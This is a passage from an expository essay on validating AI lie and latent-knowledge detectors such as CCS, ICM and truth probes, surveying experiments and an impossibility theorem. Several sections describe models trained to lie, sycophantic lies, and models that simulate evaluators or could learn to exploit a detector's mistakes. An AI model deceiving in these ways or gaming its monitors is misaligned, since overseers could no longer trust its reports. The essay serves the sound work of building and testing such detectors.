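Those ranges do not overlap, but this shows only that the index agrees with bedside diagnosis, which is often wrong. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, therefore began with 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could report whether they had been conscious. A single cutoff separated the conscious from the unconscious states without error.

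This perfect score slightly overstates the test's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same 150 people. Even if they had fixed the cutoff in advance, a test with a 2% error rate would classify all 150 people correctly about 5% of the time.

The group is especially useful because it included people in states of "disconnected consciousness", who are conscious but cut off from their surroundings. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* gives the example of anaesthetics. People under propofol or xenon are typically unresponsive and unconscious, whereas people under ketamine can be just as unresponsive and still have experiences. An index that tracked only responsiveness would have classed people in disconnected states as unconscious, so these cases could separate it from an index that tracked consciousness.

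The reports are an imperfect reference because people who had an experience and forgot it before waking would report nothing, and the researchers would count them as unconscious. But the index does not affect what people report or who gives a report, so the cases used to check it are not skewed toward its successes, as they can be with the polygraph.

### High scores in patients who cannot report

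Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cutoff to new patients. It classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%) as conscious. Of 43 patients in a vegetative state, nine scored in the same range as the conscious people in the first group.

Those nine patients may have been conscious but unable to show it. They may instead have been capable of consciousness but not conscious at the time, or their injuries may have broken the link between complexity and consciousness that holds in other people. Casarotto and colleagues conclude only that such patients "may retain a capacity for consciousness". The results from brain-injured people in the first group make a broken link less likely, but all of those people could communicate. Applying the index to patients who can't is therefore an extrapolation, as radiocarbon dating was for objects more than 5,000 years old.

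The index could also be tested against patients' responses to requests. *Illuminating consciousness* reports that some patients in a vegetative state can change their brain activity on request by thought alone. They would probably have to understand the request to do this, so if patients with high scores did it more often, that would be good evidence for the index. But a patient who does not respond may still be conscious, since deafness or difficulty with language could prevent a response.

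Later recovery provides another check. If patients with high scores regain awareness more often than those with low scores, the index has detected something important about their brains. But a patient who regains awareness months after the test was not necessarily conscious during it, and a conscious patient may never recover enough to report it. Recovery could also become as biased a reference as a confession if doctors treated patients with high scores more intensively or withdrew treatment from those with low scores. The scores would then help cause the outcomes that seemed to confirm them.

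In a newer study, *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues found that the index indicated a capacity for consciousness in every minimally conscious patient they tested, even when the brain's ordinary electrical rhythms did not. This is good evidence that the index seldom misses such patients. But these patients already show some signs of awareness, so the result does not establish what a high score means in patients who show none.

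Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, found a physical reason for low scores. In unresponsive patients, neurons in the stimulated cortex briefly stop firing, as they do in deep sleep, and this interrupts the complex response. Knowing this mechanism makes a low score easier to interpret, much as finding gas on the walls of the bulb explained errors in gas thermometers, but it does not prove that a patient with a low score has no experiences.

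A group based mainly in Moscow also applied the index in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020). This is a step towards independent replication, although two of the Milan researchers who set the original cutoff, Casarotto and Comanducci, co-wrote the paper.

More data of the same kind would not solve either instrument's main problem. Adding cases confirmed by confession would make the polygraph estimate more precise but leave it biased, so polygraph researchers need to change how they select cases. The consciousness researchers already had a sound reference, but it cannot cover patients who never report, however cases are selected, so the best available evidence about those patients is indirect.

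A latent-knowledge detector could have both problems. The labels used to test it on AI lies may depend on the detector or on something similar, and people have no sound labels for superhuman questions. Researchers can at least follow Casarotto and colleagues, whose first group included cases where appearances were misleading at the time but the truth came out later. For the pump software, these would be programs that good engineers approved but that later proved faulty.

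## AI detectors built on a model's own consistency

Some researchers have tried to build detectors using the rules of logic instead of labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and anyone can check whether a detector's readings obey this rule without knowing which is true.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the best-known method of this kind. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activation vector for each.

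The two vectors differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and partly because one is true and the other false. To remove the difference due to the final word, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. If the correct answers are about half "yes" and half "no", each average mixes true and false texts about equally, so subtracting it preserves the difference between true and false.

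A linear probe then turns each adjusted vector into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. If x⁺ is the "Yes" text and x⁻ the "No" text, training looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe could minimize that term alone by giving 0.5 to everything. The second term is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to 0, so a probe could minimize that term alone by giving 0 to everything.

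Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" for the question about cats. Its loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0 to both has a loss of 1. To answer the question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

But a probe that gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" also has a loss of 0.05, and its answer is "no". The loss is therefore the same for a probe for truth and a probe for falsehood, the same ambiguity as the mirror solution in medical testing. Burns and colleagues used labels to score the probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy. They also suggested a way to work out which group of statements is the true one without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one must be true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must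 be false, and the group the probe puts that claim in is the false one.

Across ten datasets and five models of the time, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed able to recover what a model knew even when its answers were wrong, but a list of correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the absurd list may have confused the model without making it imitate falsehoods.

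### Other features that satisfy the same rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is far from the only feature with a low CCS loss. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is

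[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0,

and the second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is just h.

The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute the number of letters from a model's activations, and training might still tend to produce probes that track truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

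One experiment tested CCS probes on film reviews that were either positive or negative. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and after each review it gave her opinion, which the experimenters had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly at predicting whether the review was positive or negative.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may have detected only whether the last word of the text, "positive" or "negative", matched the word Alice had used, rather than tracking an opinion. Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. In it, Alice sorted texts by topic, and the examples in the prompt showed her always mislabelling texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not give her answer for the final text, but nearly half the CCS probes still gave the wrong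 answer she would have given about companies, although they did well on other topics.

Burns argued that few features in a model would behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model predicts internet text better if it represents what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. They also doubt that further rules of logic would help, since other people's beliefs are largely consistent too. The method for settling the sign has the same limitation, because anyone who believes one statement and rejects another will also reject the claim that both are true.

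If many features satisfy the rule, something else must determine which one the probe finds. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between paired vectors vary most, without using consistency. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would. This suggests that CCS mostly finds the most prominent feature in the activations, and that its consistency rule has little effect on which feature it finds. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove prominent distractions by grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately, but the next most prominent feature may not be truth either.

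### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a stronger requirement than CCS. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a whole set of labels that obey simple logical rules and that the model can predict from each other. The score of a set of labels is

α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of broken rules),

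where the model estimates each label's probability after seeing all the other examples with their labels, and α sets how much predictability counts relative to the rules.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

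Under the rules, 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. Suppose we label 2 and 4 true and the others false, and the model assigns each label a 90% probability given the other three. The log probabilities add up to 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. If each label had only a 60% probability, as might happen with 2 and 3 labelled true, the sum would be −2.04. Labelling all four statements true could make each label even easier to predict, but it would break both rules. Labelling only 1 and 3 true breaks no rules, but it conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "harmless". ICM can therefore determine the sign from the wording of the statements, which CCS cannot do.

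Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and fixes any labels that break the rules. It keeps the change if the score improves. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the search goes on.

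The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels that ICM had found. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new examples:

| Task | ICM | Fine-tuning on supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
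| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | – |

The blog posts provide the best evidence for ICM. The bloggers had stated their own gender, which gave the researchers an independent reference. Five people who tried the task were right about 60% of the time, so a human simulator that copied their answers would have scored about the same. The result on misconceptions is also encouraging because ICM did not simply repeat popular beliefs. But well-informed people know those answers, so a simulator of well-informed people would have done just as well. Wen and colleagues also could not check whether Llama's training data contained the answers to these benchmarks.

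ICM did no better than guessing when tested on an arbitrary preference, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. It failed because the model did not associate good poetry with the sun. This result was expected, and it shows that ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that such methods, including ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling, work by finding the answers that are jointly most likely according to the pretrained model. This helps explain the high accuracy, but it also suggests that the methods may fail where many experts share an error, because a model that learned mostly from human writing may assign a higher probability to that error than to the truth.

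### Three harder tests

In most of these experiments, truth was probably the most prominent feature, the training examples were fairly balanced between right and wrong, and every question had an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that real uses may lack all three advantages. For each advantage, they built datasets without it, and they tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

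The methods included CCS, PCA and a simpler relative of ICM called bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples, then labels the examples again with its own earlier labels in the prompt. Earlier work had found this about as accurate as ICM, with much less compute. Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, to test easy-to-hard generalisation. They used the true labels to choose the sign of each label-free probe, so their results may overstate how accurate those probes are.

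**Prominent distractions.** In the first dataset, each school maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to pick the correct one. Canavan and colleagues then added to each prompt a sentence in which a professor endorsed the answer from one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually moved accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably reduce the effect of the professor's opinion on CCS or PCA.

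The researchers also used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the labels for leaning better than those for correctness. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, the answers of every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better. The results were similar for comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the labels for toxicity about as well as those for explicitness, or better.

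**Unbalanced examples.** Most computer programs that pass review probably work, so a training set of such programs would contain few faulty ones. This is a problem for CCS because if every claim in the training set is correct, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false. Subtracting the two averages then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". As expected, CCS and PCA did significantly worse on the maths problems when all the training solutions were correct. But they did as well as with a balanced set, or better, when all the training solutions were wrong, even though this should have caused the same problem. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising and do not explain it.

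They also tested the methods on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on comparing numbers had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger model. That probe was not trained on the unbalanced examples, so they could not affect it. But its AUROC was only 0.67 with the smaller model, so easy-to-hard generalisation was not a reliable solution either.

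**Questions without a factual answer.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good detector would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the total variance in scores that came from variation among the maths solutions. If G is the set of maths scores and X is an equal mixture of maths and opinion scores, the measure is

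½ Var(G) / Var(X).

The measure is 50% if the two kinds of statement have the same distribution of scores, and close to 100% if all the opinions get nearly the same middling score. Every method scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the two average scores are equal, a result of 60% means the opinion scores still have two-thirds of the variance of the maths scores. The measure also falls when a method gives one dataset higher scores overall, which explains part of the poor result. CCS, for example, tended to separate the maths from the politics.

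Canavan and colleagues hoped that combining methods would help, so they trained one probe on both the CCS loss and the number comparisons. They also built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, weighting each probe by how well it did on the number comparisons or by whether it agreed with the rest of the ensemble. The ensembles of PCA probes resisted political leaning, but no combination did well on all the tests. Voting by consensus can also strengthen an error that most probes share, because it reverses the sign of any probe that disagrees with the majority.

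These experiments used an artificial mixture of maths and politics, and the researchers did not test fine-tuning or models that deliberately resist a detector. The results come from two models released in 2024, so the failures may be larger or smaller in current models. But Farquhar's proof applies to models of any size, and a more capable model may represent other people's opinions more accurately.

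Canavan and colleagues could see all these failures because they had the correct answers. They warn that these methods are most needed where correct answers are unavailable, for example to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. In such cases, a detector's inadequacy "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". They recommend testing new methods on datasets with these difficulties built in, but accept that real tasks may have unforeseen ones.

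### What consistency can prove

Inconsistent answers can prove that a detector is wrong, although consistent answers may be wrong too. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, calculates how large a calibration error the inconsistency proves. A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that, for example, 80% of the statements it rates as 80% likely are true.

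Suppose a detector examines many programs and gives an average probability of 0.8 both to "this program is correct" and to "this program is faulty". If c is the share of programs that are correct, the two averages are wrong by |0.8 − c| and |0.8 − (1 − c)|. These errors add up to at least 0.6 for any c, so their average is at least 0.3. Kato calls such a lower bound a certificate, and we can calculate it without knowing which programs are correct.

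Kato tested four AI predictors on two collections of texts, asking about the topic of each text in several logically related ways. After a pilot, one of the eight combinations of predictor and collection did not qualify for the full test. For the other seven, the certificates gave proven lower bounds on the average error, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. These bounds were between about half and nine-tenths of the error estimated using the true topics. Consistency checks can therefore reveal a large part of a predictor's error, at least on simple questions like these.

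The certificates do not show which answer is wrong. In the example of the programs, the first average would be exactly right if 80% of the programs were correct, and the second if 20% were. Inconsistency also does not always imply poor calibration. Suppose half the programs are correct, and a detector gives "this program is correct" a probability of 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, but always gives "this program is faulty" a probability of 0.5. The two probabilities never add up to 1, but both sets of answers are calibrated.

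Consistent answers don't prove that a detector is calibrated. A detector that gave 0.9 to "correct" and 0.1 to "faulty" for every program would have a certificate of zero even if all the programs were faulty. Kato says a certificate of zero means only "not refuted".

### Regnault's standard applied to probes

Regnault rejected mercury thermometers because those made with different glass gave different readings, and some label-free probes fail his test of comparability too. In another of Farquhar's experiments, each film review was followed by a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed". The CCS probes differed only in the random numbers from which training started, yet many learned to detect the word perfectly and others did not. Alice's dislike of companies also divided the probes into two groups. In both cases, a researcher could have told from the disagreement alone that the probes were not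 all measuring the same thing.

When the prompt stated Alice's opinion of each review, however, this division disappeared, because her opinion was so prominent that nearly all the probes detected it. Comparability therefore revealed the problem only when the distraction affected some of the probes but not all of them.

Consistency is also weaker evidence for a detector that was trained to be consistent. Regnault's air thermometers could easily have disagreed, whereas CCS chooses its probe by how well the readings for a statement and its negation fit together. Kato shows that replacing a predictor's answers with the nearest consistent ones reduces every certificate to zero but can worsen the predictor's calibration. A fairer test would use logical rules that were not used in training, such as the rule for claims that combine two statements.

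A detector that followed a good engineer's opinion of the pump software might pass that test as well. If the prompt contained a reviewer's comment, the testers could delete or reverse it and see whether the detector's reading changed. But a model may be able to predict what a good engineer would think without any comment in the prompt. The testers would then have nothing to delete, and only separating questions could show whether the detector follows that prediction or the truth.

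## AI detectors trained on questions people can check

Most detectors are still trained on labels. Researchers fit a probe on questions people can answer and hope it also works on harder ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation. Testing this requires harder questions that a model answers wrongly, and someone who knows the right answers.

### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created such cases by training models to make mistakes on cue. They fine-tuned each of eight open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Every prompt mentions either Alice or Bob, and the models learned to answer correctly for Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake for Bob. In addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a result only if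 it is the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so he accepts 62 as the sum of 37 and 15.

The probes learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, and the most demanding test used the hardest quarter of Bob's. For sums, difficulty meant the size of the smaller number. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of a gap each probe closed:

(A − F) / (C − F),

where A is the probe's AUROC, F is the AUROC of a probe that has learned Bob's answers, and C is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions. On average F was 0.53 and C was 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of texts with opposite answers, scored 0.79 and so closed about 75% of the gap. It closed 89% when the questions were no harder than the training ones.

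Probes in the middle layers mostly kept tracking the right answer in Bob's prompts, but probes in later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best layer's probe. The rule doesn't require knowing the answers to Bob's questions, but the researchers chose it partly because they had seen later layers fail on questions with known answers.

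CCS closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Being able to train on the hard questions ought to be its main advantage, since it needs no labels.

Mallen and colleagues also used the probes to flag suspicious answers without correcting them. They measured how the readings from all the layers varied together on Alice's easy questions, then how far each new set of readings departed from that pattern. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. A flag shows only that the model is processing a question in an unusual way, so the method might also flag an honest answer to a new kind of question.

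These results are encouraging, but the mistakes were artificial. To give Bob's answer to a sum, a model probably has to work out the true answer first, so its activations likely contain the true answer. A model that had learned to repeat an engineer's oversight might never work out the truth.

### Questions that need more steps

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) made questions harder by adding steps. Their simplest statements say which country a city is in. Harder ones require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and reported mainly on Llama 3.1 8B.

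A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained usable information about the harder statements, but the probe trained on easier ones did not learn to use it. The model can judge lists of two without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country. The probes began to weaken at lists of three, where this shortcut no longer works.

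Sums gave a similar pattern. Probes trained on one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did much worse on two operations and worse still on three. Training on two operations helped little, and the AUROC on three was still below 0.65. But Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could do these sums. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, even a probe trained and tested on three operations reached an AUROC of only 0.59, so the model may not have worked out the answer. The harder statements were also longer, which could have affected the probes.

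A maze task from Villuri and colleagues shows more clearly what happens when a model has not worked out the answer. The prompt lists an ant's moves on a grid and proposes a final position. Each false position is the true end of another path, so the position alone does not reveal whether it is correct. The small model answered "yes" every time, as it had with logical conclusions. For paths of two or three moves, a probe had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own output scores. For four to six moves, the figures fell to 0.58 and 0.54. A detector of a model's knowledge should give a weak signal when the model knows little, so the low scores on long paths are some evidence in favour of the probe.

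Villuri and colleagues also examined the probe that had reached 0.964 on logical conclusions while the model's answers were no better than chance. They removed the premises from the prompt, which makes it impossible to tell whether a conclusion follows, and a probe still reached 0.817. Many of the false conclusions evidently sounded implausible on their own. When the false conclusion used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them. The probe had therefore found evidence of logical reasoning, but part of its high average came from plausibility, which a human simulator would also track.

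Probes may work better on more capable models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on statements without "not" and tested them on negated ones. The probes beat chance (an AUROC above 0.5) on all six topics with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and on none with the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Beating chance is a low bar, but probes trained on simple statements also worked on question answering. In Mallen's experiments too, the probes closed more of the gap in more capable models.

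A probe's accuracy can depend as much on the layer as on the model. Poulis and colleagues found that probes in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B almost always ranked true statements above false ones when the statements were simple, but did the reverse when the statements were negated. A statement without "not" is true exactly when it matches a city with its own country, so a probe in an early layer may detect only the match. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

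The probes also failed a comparability test. Probes fitted on statements without the question "Is the following correct?" did consistently worse on statements about counting that were preceded by it, even though the question does not change whether a statement is true.

### Other kinds of truth and other kinds of lie

A detector may also have to handle questions of a new kind, whether or not they are harder. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these did well on the others.

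Nearly all of the same probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again with a made-up biography in which the user claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. When used to distinguish cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.55.

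The result was similar when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. True statements then broke the instruction, so Ying and colleagues counted them as lies. By this standard, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked whether the model followed the instruction would score near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, which suggests they tracked neither consistently.

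A single probe trained on all these datasets did well on each. The model therefore has a direction that covers sycophantic lies too, but the researchers found it only by training on labelled examples of those lies. Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained detector may still miss new types of deception.

One measure predicted very accurately how well a probe would transfer to a new dataset, accounting for 98% of the variation in AUROC. It amounts to the correlation between the probe's scores on the new dataset and those of a second probe fitted to that dataset. But fitting the second probe requires labels from the new dataset, so nobody could calculate this measure for questions whose answers people cannot check.

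Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies better in the original 70-billion-parameter text predictor (AUROC 0.74) than in the version trained to be a chat assistant (0.62). A probe's readings can also shift within a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that after a probe was fitted to a model's first answers and left unchanged, its readings moved with whichever answer the model kept after the user's next message.

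### Perfect aliasing

Some of these failures may have a simple cause, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Two quantities are perfectly aliased if they have the same value in every training example. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, the true bit and the prescribed answer agree whenever the model is answering the ally and differ whenever it is answering the rival:

| | Ally, bit is 0 | Ally, bit is 1 | Rival, bit is 0 | Rival, bit is 1 |
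|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the ally trials, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are identical. Fitting a probe to either set of labels therefore produces the same probe, and more ally trials cannot show which quantity it measures.

On the rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so if the probe's AUROC for truth is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth over three training runs, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial could still read the true bit at that layer, with an AUROC of 1.000, so the ally-trained probe's low score for truth does not show that the model had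 learned to hide the truth.

A probe affected by perfect aliasing may or may not track truth. In two models that had learned to always give the rival the same answer, regardless of the bit, ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

A second experiment shows that ordinary validation on held-out ally trials cannot establish whether a probe will work on rival trials. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions to deceive the rival and applied two probes. One was refitted on the ally trials for each wording, and the other was fitted once on a reference wording and then frozen. With one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986.

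Freezing a probe does not always work either. When Jayabahu applied probes fitted on the original game to a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282.

Jayabahu says the most important limit is that the successful probe may only be reading a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. In the version where the model had to infer the bit, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance until after layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model in that version learned to deceive reliably. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples, so separating the two quantities may not explain all of its advantage. Fitting it also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which nobody would have for a model that has not yet been caught.

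### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about training a model to be honest. In their setting, an evaluator makes its best guess at the truth, and the model receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. The developers can choose the training situations and the learning algorithm, but the reward can depend only on what they observe, such as the model's answers. A model is "robustly capable" on a set of situations if it gets the highest possible expected reward in each one.

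The first theorem covers training in which evaluators make mistakes that the model can learn to predict. Under some technical conditions, every robustly capable model is then an evaluation simulator. For example, if engineers always overlook a certain timing fault, the model gets the most reward by saying that programs with that fault are correct. Random mistakes do not have this effect, because the model cannot predict them.

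The second theorem is the impossibility result. It has three main conditions:

1. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations.
2. The evaluator does make mistakes in some other situation.
3. The training method is indifferent between robustly capable models, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The theorem states that such a method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. The proof compares two goals:

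- Goal U gives 1 for the answer most likely to be true and 0 for any other.
- Goal V gives 1 for the answer the evaluator would give and 0 for any other.

In the training situations the evaluator is always right, so U and V reward the same answers. A model that pursues V everywhere gets a perfect score in training, and a training method that is indifferent between U and V may produce such a model. When the evaluator is wrong, the model gives the evaluator's wrong answer. For the pump software, the training programs might contain only faults that the engineers can find, and the difference between pursuing U and pursuing V would first appear on a program with a subtler fault.

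Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question asks for the value of one of those variables. These assumptions make honest reporting easier, so the problem does not come from a gap between human and machine concepts.

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the third condition. If training could produce any model with full marks, and an evaluation simulator gets full marks, the conclusion follows almost immediately. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the theorem does not establish how likely they are to produce an evaluation simulator. Christiano and colleagues left the same question open when they could not say which reporter training would find. The theorem does show that perfect labels are not enough to guarantee honesty, and that any guarantee must come from something that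 favours honest models over simulators.

The theorem concerns training that depends only on a model's behaviour, so it does not rule out tools that read the model's internals. A probe can give different readings for two models that behave identically. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such tools for feedback in training. But if developers rewarded a model for good readings, the tool would become part of the evaluator, and the model might learn to exploit the tool's mistakes.

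### Why reading the internals may not be enough

A probe can use more than behaviour, but it is usually trained on the same human labels. If human opinion is correct on every training example, the labels for truth and for opinion are identical, so the same probe fits both best, as in the ally trials.

The model's internals can still help separate truth from human opinion when the labels fit both. A linear probe can find only what the model represents in a simple form at the chosen layer. If truth is represented that way and human opinion is not, the probe will track truth. This may be why the middle layers worked better in Mallen's quirky models. In the models Jayabahu plotted, whenever the ally-trained probe was backwards at the final layer, it had ranked the rival trials perfectly at some earlier layer. These models seem to have represented the correct answer in earlier layers and the answer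 to give in later ones.

That order is natural when a model has to work out the truth before it can distort it, but less so for human opinion. A model can learn what engineers tend to say about a program directly from their writing, without first working out whether the program is correct. Opinion could then appear in the same layers as truth, or earlier, and choosing a middle layer would not help.

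### Separating questions

The most direct remedy is to include separating questions, as Jayabahu did by adding the rival trials. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to test eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception. The study began with 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered factual questions once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

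In these conversations, the instructions alone predicted whether the answer was true, because only the characters gave false answers. A probe could have scored perfectly by detecting the character. To check for this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed the true answers after the character's instructions, and many of the probes failed.

To find out what the probes were tracking, they built three more tests, each of which sets truth against a different rival:

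| Rival quantity | How the test separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| How likely the model is to give the answer | Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes the likelier one |
| What a character believes | The prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to say so |
| Whether the answer follows instructions | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]" |

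All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on elementary facts, together with answers in which truth and obedience conflict. It passed all three tests and was also the best at telling the characters' falsehoods from the truth. This is good evidence that a simple linear probe can do much better when its training examples separate truth from other properties the probe might detect instead.

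But researchers can rule out only the alternatives to truth that they have thought of. None of the tests in the table rules out informed human opinion, so a human simulator could pass them all. The questions about the characters all had well-known answers, and the researchers discarded any that the ordinary assistant got wrong.

To rule it out for the pump software, testers would need many programs that engineers had wrongly approved, so that luck couldn't explain the result. These approvals would be real mistakes, unlike the invented endorsements in Canavan's stress tests. Even then, a detector that followed the judgment of better-informed engineers would pass, though it could miss a fault that nobody has discovered.

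## Testing AI detectors on planted knowledge and known lies

Researchers usually create their own test cases because it is hard to collect programs that engineers wrongly approved and later found to be faulty. They give a model a secret, a false belief or a reason to lie, and see whether the detector finds it. They know the correct result because they set up the case themselves, as LIGO's physicists did when they secretly injected fake signals.

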